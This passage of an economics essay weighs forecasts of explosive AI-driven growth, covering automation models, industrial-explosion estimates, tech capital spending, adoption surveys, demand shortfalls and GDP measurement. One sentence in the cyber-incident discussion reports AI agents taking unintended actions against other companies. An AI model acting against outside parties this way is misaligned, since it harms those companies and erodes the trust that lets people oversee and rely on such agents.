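In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI takes over about 27 percent of all human work by 2030, twice the 13 percent threshold. But nearly all of the growth in their model comes from cheaper work, because it sets the elasticity at 0.5 and leaves out the feedback loops through software and chips. Their model is the better guide to the next few years, while Davidson and colleagues show what could follow if automation spread through research and kept spreading.

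### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Mathematics was an early example of AI transforming a field of research. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A month earlier, OpenAI had published AI-generated methods for multiplying whole numbers and computing Fourier transforms, a standard operation in signal processing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *The Mathocalypse*.

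None of this should have shown up in GDP by December. Nobody sells proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and the new algorithms need only very slightly fewer steps than the old ones. By Hulten's theorem, a tiny saving on a small part of the economy's costs adds almost nothing to output. The results show that many discoveries can arrive quickly without visibly changing growth, at least for a time.

They are weaker evidence about the long run. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries before engineers built modern cryptography on prime numbers, so the economic value of a proof may appear much later or in an unexpected field.

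Mathematics is also close to the best case for automated research. AI can try an argument, have a computer check every step and try again within minutes, without needing patients, materials or building permits. AI's success in mathematics makes rapid progress in software more believable, since programs are also easy to test. It is much weaker evidence for rapid progress in medicine or energy. A better test in those fields would be whether more drugs pass clinical trials or the cost of electricity falls faster than before.

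## Building and paying for data centres, robots and factories

AI that could do every job would still need chips, power stations and robots for physical work, all of which have to be built and paid for. How fast the economy can then grow depends on the share of its output that it reinvests and how much capital it needs to produce each unit of output.

### How fast machines can build machines

In an ordinary economy, a second factory is of little use without workers to staff it. If machines did all the work, the economy could grow just by building more machines, at this rate:

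growth = share of output reinvested ÷ capital needed per unit of yearly output − depreciation

Korinek and colleagues put US capital at about 3.5 times yearly output and depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year, at 5 percent. If a fully automated economy had the same numbers and reinvested half of its output, then for every 100 units of output it would have 350 units of capital and add 50 more, or 14 percent. Subtracting the 5 percent that wears out leaves growth of about 9 percent a year. If the economy needed only 0.5 units of capital per unit of output, the same 50 new units would equal its whole existing stock, and growth after depreciation would be 95 percent.

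| Capital per unit of yearly output | 20% reinvested | 50% reinvested | 100% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1% | 9% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 28% | 62% |
| 1 | 15% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 95% | 195% |

With today's capital-to-output ratio of 3.5, growth stays below 30 percent a year even if nobody consumes anything. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the economy also needs much less capital for each unit of output.

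An economy focused on expansion might need less capital for each unit of output than today's economy does. Much of today's capital consists of houses, offices and shops, which such an economy would not need to copy. Many factories also stand idle at night and at weekends, and a plant that runs three shifts instead of one makes about three times as much with the same equipment. But the capital stock would also include more robots and chips, which wear out quickly. If machines lasted only about four years, depreciation would rise to 25 percent a year, and the 95 percent in the example would fall to 75 percent.

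### The case for a yearly doubling

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated US economy could double its physical output about once a year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse had already argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably lead to explosive industrial growth. Binder adds detailed data on how industries supply each other.

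The data come from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed set is for 2017 and has 402 industries. Binder works out what each industry uses up per dollar of output, what equipment and buildings it needs, and how fast they wear out. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest if all output goes back into production. An economy with this mix makes mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings, and very few consumer goods. By the formula above, an economy that reinvests everything and doubles every year has about one unit of capital per unit of output, less than a third of today's ratio.

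Robots cost little compared with the wages they save. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, each paid about $70,000 a year. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about 10 cents' worth of robots and 5 cents' worth of data centres. Since workers receive 60 percent of income, replacing all of them would take extra capital worth less than a tenth of one year's output. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years.

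*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, in which Binder sets out the full method, adds the obstacles step by step:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and plants keep their present hours | 14 months | 84% |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 months | 75% |
| Plants run the long hours they could manage in an emergency | 11 months | 120% |
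| Mining needs twice as much capital, and new plants take time to build | 14 months | 80% |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 38% |

Even the last row is above the usual threshold for explosive growth. The estimate includes buildings, power stations, poorer ores and construction time, but not land or the time it takes to get permits. A later instalment, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, explicitly assumes no regulatory delays.

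Delays cost more the faster an economy grows, because steel in a half-built factory produces nothing while everything else is doubling. Part 3 gives a simple formula for this, in continuously compounded rates:

growth × e^(growth × delay) = growth without any delay

Growth slows when there is a delay between making the materials for a plant and opening it. An economy that would double every 10 months if new capital started work at once would double every 14 months with a six-month delay, every 22 months with a two-year delay, and every 35 months with a five-year delay. Doubling every 35 months is growth of 27 percent a year. Waiting for a permit before construction slows growth less, because firms can apply early and use the materials elsewhere in the meantime.

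Energy could also slow growth. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an economy running on solar panels and batteries or on nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

In the comments on Part 1, one reader objects that chip production could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is extremely complex and has long lead times. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but concedes that the input-output tables could hide such a bottleneck inside a larger sector. The objection is serious because these tables measure purchases in dollars, and when only one company can make a machine, offering a high price does not quickly bring in a second supplier.

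Another reader wonders who would buy all the output. Binder's essay partly answers this question. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for three doublings of output, provided people have the income to pay for it.

Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone else could move to that task. The weak-link formula gives the same limit when tasks cannot replace each other at all. Binder suggests that someone would probably have automated the remaining task by then, but this is only a guess.

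The calculations are good evidence that shortages of ore, machinery or robots would not hold a fully automated economy to 2 or 3 percent growth. They give no reason to think full automation is near, and Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to AGI. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

### Starting from today's factories

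The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machine builders and their suppliers. The US economy has many hospitals, restaurants and offices but few machine-tool makers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how long the shift to a machine-building economy would take if full automation became possible today and people kept consuming at least as much as they do now.

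In a simplified version, the automated sector is a new economy growing inside the old one. Investors put a fixed share of GDP into it each year, and it reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13 percent of GDP, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. With just 0.1 percent, it still doubles in about twelve years, because the reinvested output compounds.

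The full model tracks 71 industries. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country now makes far less of them than rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly, since they are already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size. If the economy invests up to half of its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

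By this measure, growth averages about 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent during the second. If the economy invests at most 30 percent of output and new capital takes a year to become productive, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, which means growth of about 11 percent a year. So even in a calculation designed to show how fast an automated economy could grow, growth takes several years after full automation to become explosive. Growth during those years would still be faster than any rich country has sustained.

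### The robots in *AI 2027*

The special economic zones in *AI 2027* would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, which is close to Binder's estimate. The scenario's growth rate for the whole economy is harder to reach. Its side note implies growth of 200 percent a year. Even if the economy reinvested everything it made, growing that fast would require a capital stock worth only about six months of output, a seventh of today's ratio of capital to output.

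Binder's main estimate is not that fast, but a more speculative one in Part 3 is. There, an automated economy doubles every four to eight months by changing how it produces things. For example, it needs no office buildings and builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It also returns to some methods from as early as 1947, when US industry used more labour and less machinery for each unit of output. Robots would make labour cheap again, so these methods would be profitable. The speed in *AI 2027* is therefore conceivable without new technology, but only at the fast end of Binder's range.

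The timing is a bigger problem, because the boom comes only about six months after superintelligence. Part 2 finds that energy output cannot double within two years of full automation, even if everything above today's consumption goes into growth.

Robots are not the main obstacle. Part 2 cites an Epoch AI estimate that firms could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. The 12 million a year in *AI 2027* is within that range but comes more than a year earlier. According to the same estimate, production of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, to reach 12 million a year by the end of 2028, firms would already need to be making 5 to 7 million a year in December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the scenario.

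The scenario gets around this by converting car plants, which is reasonable because robots and cars use similar parts. The robots also wouldn't need much electricity. Binder assumes that each draws about one kilowatt, so 12 million would use about 12 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the US generating capacity given in *AI 2027*.

The scenario doesn't leave enough time to build everything else, especially power stations, before the whole economy takes off. Kokotajlo and his co-authors can reply that superintelligence would invent faster ways to build. Binder's calculations exclude new technology, so they cannot rule this out. But the 2028 boom would then depend on inventions that nobody can yet describe, and on deploying them at industrial scale within about six months.

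### The capital behind 15 percent growth

Korinek and colleagues reach 15.4 percent growth in their extreme scenario without robots or full automation, but by 2030 that economy has 56.3 percent more capital than it would have without AI. With GDP of $33.6 trillion and 3.5 units of capital per unit of output, the capital stock without AI would be about $118 trillion, so the extra capital would be about $66 trillion.

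| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in 2030 above the path without AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| The same in dollars | $2.7 trillion | $16 trillion | $66 trillion |
| Per year, if spread over the three and a half years from mid-2026 | $0.8 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $19 trillion |

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts all US private investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed capital at about $5.5 trillion for 2026. The extreme scenario would need more than three times that amount every year on top of normal investment. The substantial scenario would need investment to nearly double.

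The model does not check whether anyone could build this much capital in the time available. It assumes instead that for every 1 percent rise in the yearly rent that capital earns, the stock of capital grows by 3 percent. Korinek and colleagues took this relationship from earlier work by Ben Moll and two co-authors and halved its strength, partly because the response in that work takes decades. They then tested other values:

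| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its rent | 1% | 3% (main version) | 6% | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: extra capital | 33.5% | 56.3% | 67.1% | 82.2% |
| Extreme: GDP gain | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Extreme: change in average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Substantial: GDP gain | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |

If capital responds only a third as strongly, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls by about a third. Wages are even more sensitive, because machines stay scarce and their owners can charge more for them. The average worker ends up poorer than without AI, even though the country is a fifth richer.

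But even with the weakest response in the table, the extreme scenario has about $39 trillion of extra capital by 2030, or $11 trillion a year, which is twice today's total private investment. The test therefore leaves out the case that matters most for the date, in which firms cannot build that much so quickly.

The dollar figures are probably too high, because the model assumes that all capital, including AI chips, wears out at 5 percent a year. Equipment that lasts four years has to earn back its cost much faster, so a smaller stock could produce the same output, though firms would have to keep replacing it. Foreign investors could also supply part of the money. Even so, the capital requirement is a strong reason to doubt 15 percent growth by 2030, no matter how capable AI becomes. The modest scenario needs about $0.8 trillion a year, close to what a few technology companies already plan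 to spend worldwide.

### What five companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most investment in AI data centres. Wachter and Wachter collected the companies' capital spending from their financial reports:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
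| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The forecast for 2026 comes mostly from the companies themselves. No company had given a figure for 2027 by June 2026, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, leases and other disclosures. Part of the money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and part is spent outside the United States. Still, the 2026 forecast is well above the peak of about 1.5 percent of GDP reached in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

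Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, use this spending to infer how productive the companies expect AI to be. In their model, a firm keeps adding equipment until the last dollar spent earns only the required return. If productivity in the AI sector doubles, firms in the sector want twice as much capital.

They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion, which would have been just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they are on course to spend $2,452 billion. Suppose they enlarge the stock to X times its old size in the first year and then only replace what wears out. Their spending over the four years, divided by the original stock, is:

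0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × X = 2,452 ÷ 620

The solution is X = 2.7, so the spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has risen to 2.7 times its old level. The sector produced about 3 percent of US output before the boom. Making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points of growth a year.

Wachter and Wachter then add the possibility of two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030:

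| Further booms | Assumed chance | GDP gain by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

The average gain, weighted by these chances, is 26 percent, or a little over 3 points a year for seven years. Most of it comes from the later booms. Wachter and Wachter give each of these a 50 percent chance because that represents maximum uncertainty. The spending data provide no evidence about the later booms, so only the first 5 percent rests on investment figures.

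Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that even the 5 percent figure reflects what managers believe. Many managers can make the same mistake, as when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the 1990s than customers needed. Each company can also have good reason to seek the largest share of a market, even though only one can get it. The estimates also vary widely between companies. Amazon's spending implies that productivity will double, while Oracle's implies a sixfold rise.

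The estimate also depends on the five companies' plans for 2027. If they only matched their 2026 spending, X would be 2.4 and the GDP gain without further booms would be about 4 percent. If they spent half as much as in 2026, X would be about 2.0 and that gain about 3 percent. So these companies expect AI to pay off on a scale well beyond Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but their spending does not imply explosive growth.

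### From revenue to computing power

Investors pay for chips because they expect profits, more chips produce better AI, and better AI should bring in more revenue. Most scenarios assume that this cycle continues. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026 but spends $40 billion on computing, so even this very successful company needs money from investors.

Actual AI revenue is still far below what would justify the investment. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15 percent return. With another 25 percent for depreciation, $100 of AI equipment has to earn $40 a year after running costs. The stock of equipment in their model grows by about $1 trillion during the first boom, so yearly earnings have to rise by about $420 billion. In March 2026, the highest estimate of AI revenue was about $60 billion a year. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because companies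 such as Meta and Alphabet also use AI to sell more advertising.

Some of the risk comes from relying on a few customers. The estimate for Amazon's 2027 spending relies partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of Amazon's chips, five of them for Anthropic. At Wachter and Wachter's figure of $12.5 billion a gigawatt, Anthropic's share would cost about $63 billion to build. That equipment would have to earn about $25 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in the spring of 2026. If the AI companies' sales stopped growing, the cloud companies would have expensive equipment and too few customers able to pay for it.

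If investors came to doubt that this revenue will arrive, share prices would fall first, but that would not directly stop construction. It would matter most for companies that have to raise money from investors, such as Oracle, which announced a $50 billion financing programme in February. Companies have also signed contracts years ahead. By March, Microsoft had committed $197 billion to leases that had not yet begun. A fall in share prices in late 2026 would therefore affect the supply of computing power mainly from 2028 on, and only if companies also cut their plans.

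A rough calculation shows how much a cut would matter. With a quarter of the equipment wearing out each year, the five companies' stock would be worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2026. That is at least level with *AI 2027*, which puts the value of all active AI computing equipment in the world at $1 trillion that year, although the real figure includes some warehouses. If computing power, the source of about half of normal AI progress in the scenario, grows in line with the value of the stock, and algorithms keep improving at their usual pace, the effect is:

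| Spending in 2027 | Growth of the stock in 2027 | Time needed for a year's normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| $1,090 billion, as estimated in June | 51% | 12 months |
| $755 billion, the same as in 2026 | 28% | 15 months |
| $378 billion, half as much | 1% | 23 months |

If spending stayed at its 2026 level from 2027 on, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research would move from the end of 2028 to about late 2029. If a financial crash halved spending and it stayed at that level, the date would move to late 2030, a delay of only about two years.

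The delay could be shorter, because chips improve each year and the same money buys more computing power. It could also be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too. If revenue fell short because AI was less useful than expected, the forecast growth would not arrive even with more time.

A cut in data centre spending would affect the economy sooner than AI research, because construction counts towards GDP while it is under way, whether or not the finished buildings ever make a profit. Little might remain after the boom, since most of the chips that companies buy in 2026 will need replacing by about 2030, leaving only a few years to earn back their cost. US railway companies eventually abandoned about 63 percent of their track, but only decades after laying it, and trains used it in the meantime.

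## Adoption, spending and what GDP leaves out

AI chips that last about four years pay for themselves only if firms adopt AI quickly and customers buy what it produces. Moll and Imas list both among five conditions that must all hold for a rich country to grow more than 10 percent a year within the next 10 to 15 years:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated.
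3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy large amounts of economic value.
5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

### Whether all five must hold

If five independent conditions each have a 50 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 3 percent, compared with 25 percent for two conditions. The case against fast growth is therefore much weaker if some of the five are unnecessary.

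Growth can reach double digits without explosive technological progress. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches it with almost no contribution from research, and Erdil and Besiroglu's model does so with no new technology, once AI workers can do every job. Automated research matters more for keeping growth high after firms have automated existing work. It may also make AI good enough to do that work, but this requires faster progress only in AI software, not in every field.

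Automation has to be fast to produce double-digit growth, but it doesn't have to reach the whole economy. In Epoch AI's GATE model, automating 30 percent of tasks can be enough.

A cyber incident would have to destroy about $1.6 trillion of US output in a year to directly cut growth from 15 percent to 10 percent. Lost trust could do more damage. AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI have already taken unintended actions against other companies, and Fortune suggests that this alone might slow adoption.

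### Why firms change slowly

The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. They gained much more once every machine had its own motor and they could arrange the floor around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

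The microprocessor also spread slowly. It came out in 1971 and was still not widely used by 1990. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, says a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

An insurance company that wants AI to settle claims faces similar delays. The software may assess a claim in seconds, but first the company has to clean up its old records, connect its systems, decide which claims still need a person and retrain its staff. All of this costs money before it saves any, so productivity can fall at first. The company is also liable if the software wrongly refuses a claim. If employees check every decision, the company can settle only as many claims as they have time to check. In medicine and law, licensing rules reserve some work for qualified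 people, however good the software is.

### Firms that use AI and work done with it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question from "producing goods or services" to any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent around the start of October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

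Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averages the six surveys up to early October and finds that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. The series may soon break again because the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October, after an executive order changed the government's name for AI.

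Other sources give much higher figures. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data come from the payments company Ramp and cover only Ramp's customers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025 and finds that most of the disagreement comes from what each one counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of US firms but employ only 27 percent of workers, so a survey that counts all firms equally mostly describes small businesses, while one that weights firms by their number of employees mostly describes large ones.

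| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI | August 2026 | 56% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US firms that use AI in any business function | September–October 2026 | 25% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| US work in which AI takes part (Korinek and colleagues' estimate) | Mid-2026 | 1.4% |

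The last row matters most for growth but is also the least certain, because no survey measures it directly. Other evidence also suggests light use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

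### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

People who expect fast growth reply that AI needs no new wiring. It runs on phones and computers that people already own, and two-fifths of US workers were using it at work three years after ChatGPT came out. Comparing that figure with electricity's adoption overstates how far AI has spread. The 1920 date for electricity refers to its share of all horsepower, and the nearest equivalent for AI is its share of work, not the share of people who have tried it.

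Growth rates are a fairer test. AI's share of work has to grow 35 percent a year to reach Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030, and 85 percent a year to reach the substantial one. The share of workers who use generative AI daily grew 32 percent in the year to November 2025. The share of firms using AI has since grown about 42 percent in less than 11 months. These rates are closest to the one the modest scenario requires, but AI's share of work could grow much faster than the number of users if each user gives AI more work.

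Adoption also shows signs of slowing. In August 2026 the share of Ramp's business customers that pay for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points, and Fortune reports that growth is slowing most outside technical industries. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, believes AI companies have not yet built a product, other than coding agents, that meaningfully raises the productivity of most office workers.

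A better argument for fast adoption is that AI agents could do much of the reorganising themselves. An agent can read old records, write the code that connects two systems, and draft new procedures. At Anthropic, AI took over about a quarter of research and development work within months, but its staff build the tool they are adopting, and much of their work is already in code and text. An insurer's agents could connect its systems in days, but the insurer might still have to wait for a regulator's approval or for its managers to accept the legal risk.

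New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms already use AI more, but a new insurer still needs licences, capital and a reputation. Agents will probably shorten the delay in office work from decades to years, but they help much less in hospitals or construction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also expects AI to spread more slowly than most people assume, although he thinks the technology will keep improving very fast.

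### Spending on what becomes cheap

Even if firms adopt AI quickly, people may not keep spending a large share of their money on what it makes. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), by the economist Diane Coyle, compares AI with printing and electricity. Scribes in fifteenth-century Europe copied perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year, and within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were making millions of books. An hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second in the late twentieth. Yet electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing is 0.5 percent.

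By Hulten's theorem, halving the cost of electricity would raise British output by only about 1 percent, and halving the cost of printing by a quarter of a percent. Coyle expects cheaper AI to have a similarly small effect, as spending moves towards human relationships, trust and handmade things.

Some of that spending could still go to people even if machines could do everything. Audiences at live concerts, for example, want a human performer. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that workers have received such a large share of income mainly because production needed them, and that fully functional robots would remove that reason. Workers' share would then depend on how much people want human work for its own sake.

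Spending on things that only people can make could slow GDP growth. Suppose the output of those things stays constant while the output of machine-made goods and services grows 30 percent a year. If buyers spend half their money on each, GDP grows 15 percent. Growth falls below 10 percent only when less than a third of spending goes to machine-made goods and services.

Double-digit growth therefore does not require spending on automated products to stay as high as it is now. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario already allows for a fall in that spending. Coyle's figures for electricity and printing come from long after prices in those industries fell. They are good evidence that growth from a cheap technology eventually fades, but they don't rule out a decade of very fast growth before it does.

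### Who buys the output

Automation can also reduce total consumer spending. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn, while owners of capital spend 50 cents. If the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, consumer spending falls from 74 to 68 percent of national income. Layoffs, and the fear of them, reduce spending further.

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah turned this argument into a fictional memo dated June 2028, which they call "a scenario, not a prediction". It appears online as OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. In the memo, AI agents have replaced a large part of the white-collar workforce, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent and prices are falling. Actual share prices dropped in the days after publication, and Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know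 What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described this as perhaps the first market dip that a self-published work of fiction had helped to cause. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight (Fortune, 2026).

The usual reply is that owners can invest the money they save. If they spend the missing 6 percent of national income on data centres and factories, total spending does not fall. That increase in investment would be more than three times the rise, as a share of GDP, in the five big technology companies' capital spending between 2022 and 2026. But 15 percent growth would need far more investment than that, so an economy growing so fast would be more likely to run short of materials than of buyers.

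Investment cannot replace consumer spending indefinitely, because most factories and data centres are profitable only if someone eventually buys what they help to make. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and could leave AI developers with a consumer market too small to make further innovation profitable. This would slow growth but not necessarily cause a crash.

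Falling prices also help. If a worker's pay falls 10 percent while prices fall 15 percent, the new pay buys about 6 percent more than the old. But debts do not fall with prices. If a fixed mortgage payment took 30 percent of the old pay, the money left after the payment buys less than 1 percent more than before.

Policy is the best protection against a spiral. Central banks can cut interest rates, although not far below zero, and governments can send people money. In April 2020, US unemployment rose above 14 percent, but government payments were so large that households' total disposable income went up. Governments would have to act before any tax windfall from AI arrived, and they might be too slow.

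The effect on pay also depends on which part of a job AI takes over. *What will be scarce?* describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on this point. Accounting software removed the simpler tasks from bookkeeping, so fewer people qualified for the work that remained, and wages rose. Inventory systems removed the harder tasks from warehouse work, which led to more jobs at lower pay.

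The Citrini scenario has the same weakness as the boom scenarios, because it also assumes that firms adopt AI extremely quickly. Its unemployment rate of 10.2 percent would mean about ten million more Americans out of work than in early 2026. Tabarrok notes that when the Census Bureau asked firms that winter how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7 percent reported no change, and slightly more firms reported an increase than a decrease. Imas considers buyers one of the conditions for fast growth, but has also argued, in a conversation with Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that a collapse in demand is unlikely.

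A demand shortfall is therefore a better reason to expect a recession along the way than to expect slow growth for 15 years. At 15 percent growth, an economy makes up a 5 percent loss of output in about four months, while at 2 percent it takes more than two and a half years. The lasting danger is that firms stop investing because sales are weak.

### What GDP does not count

GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If a tenant asks a free chatbot to explain a lease instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP falls by $300, although the tenant may get much the same help. Such uses are common. Allen reports that about half of the US population used generative AI outside work in November 2025, more than the share of workers who used it on the job.

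The value that GDP leaves out is probably still small compared with the growth in AI scenarios. If 135 million Americans, about half of all adults, each got $100 a month in benefits from free AI, the total would be $162 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of GDP. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. For GDP to miss 10 points of growth in a single year, each of those users would have to gain about $23,000 in unmeasured benefits.

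Improvements in quality are harder to value. Two versions of a chatbot may both cost $20 a month, even if the newer one can do a task that used to take an accountant a day. The newsletter Import AI describes an estimate that the US "AI economy" was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. Multiplying that growth by the sector's 0.8 percent share of GDP would add about 21 percentage points to US growth. That method is unreliable for such large changes, and using logarithms instead gives 2.7 points. Even that may overstate the gain in welfare, because people rarely get 27 times as much value from 27 times as many answers.

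GDP also mismeasures some of what firms spend on AI. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that companies often record the cost of training a model as an everyday expense, so GDP does not count it as investment the way it counts a new factory. GDP does include the huge spending on data centres, so it can overstate what AI adds at first and understate the later gains in other industries. The US accounts have no separate line for AI, so the BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, estimated its effect indirectly from industry data.

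These gaps affect whether a forecast counts as correct. If measured GDP grows 3 percent and free services add another half point of welfare, a forecast of 3.5 percent would be right for living standards but too high for GDP. Many forecasters don't address the difference. Cunningham's comparison of growth forecasts has a column for consumer surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay, and the entry for Goldman Sachs is "not discussed".

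The boom in *AI 2027* would show up in GDP, because someone would buy or build most of its robots, factories and power stations, and GDP counts those. If they don't appear in the figures, faulty statistics would be a poor explanation. GDP could, however, miss part of a gain in living standards that comes from free chatbots. Forecasters who expect most of the benefits of AI to be free should therefore choose another measure in advance, such as how much people would have to be paid to give up AI for a month.

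## What trials, firms and national accounts show so far

Arguments about very high growth use evidence from the long record of world output, trials of AI at work, and recent US productivity figures. Only the long record includes periods when the growth rate rose tenfold, so the historical case for explosive growth starts there.

### Ten thousand years of growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson asked whether world output could grow more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. He started from two conflicting trends. Income per person in the leading economies has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. That growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred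 to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent within a few decades. A curve that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to the data reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson does not treat this date as a forecast, but he wants to know why such a simple curve fits so well.

He explains this as a feedback loop between population and ideas. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people. Suppose technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and the number of people an economy can feed is proportional to its technology. When the population doubles, the growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, which is why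 the fitted curve becomes infinite on a particular date. If ideas get harder to find, the doubling times shrink more slowly.

Around 1880, people in the leading economies began having fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterward. Besiroglu adds in Asterisk that biology limits population growth to a few percent a year in any case.

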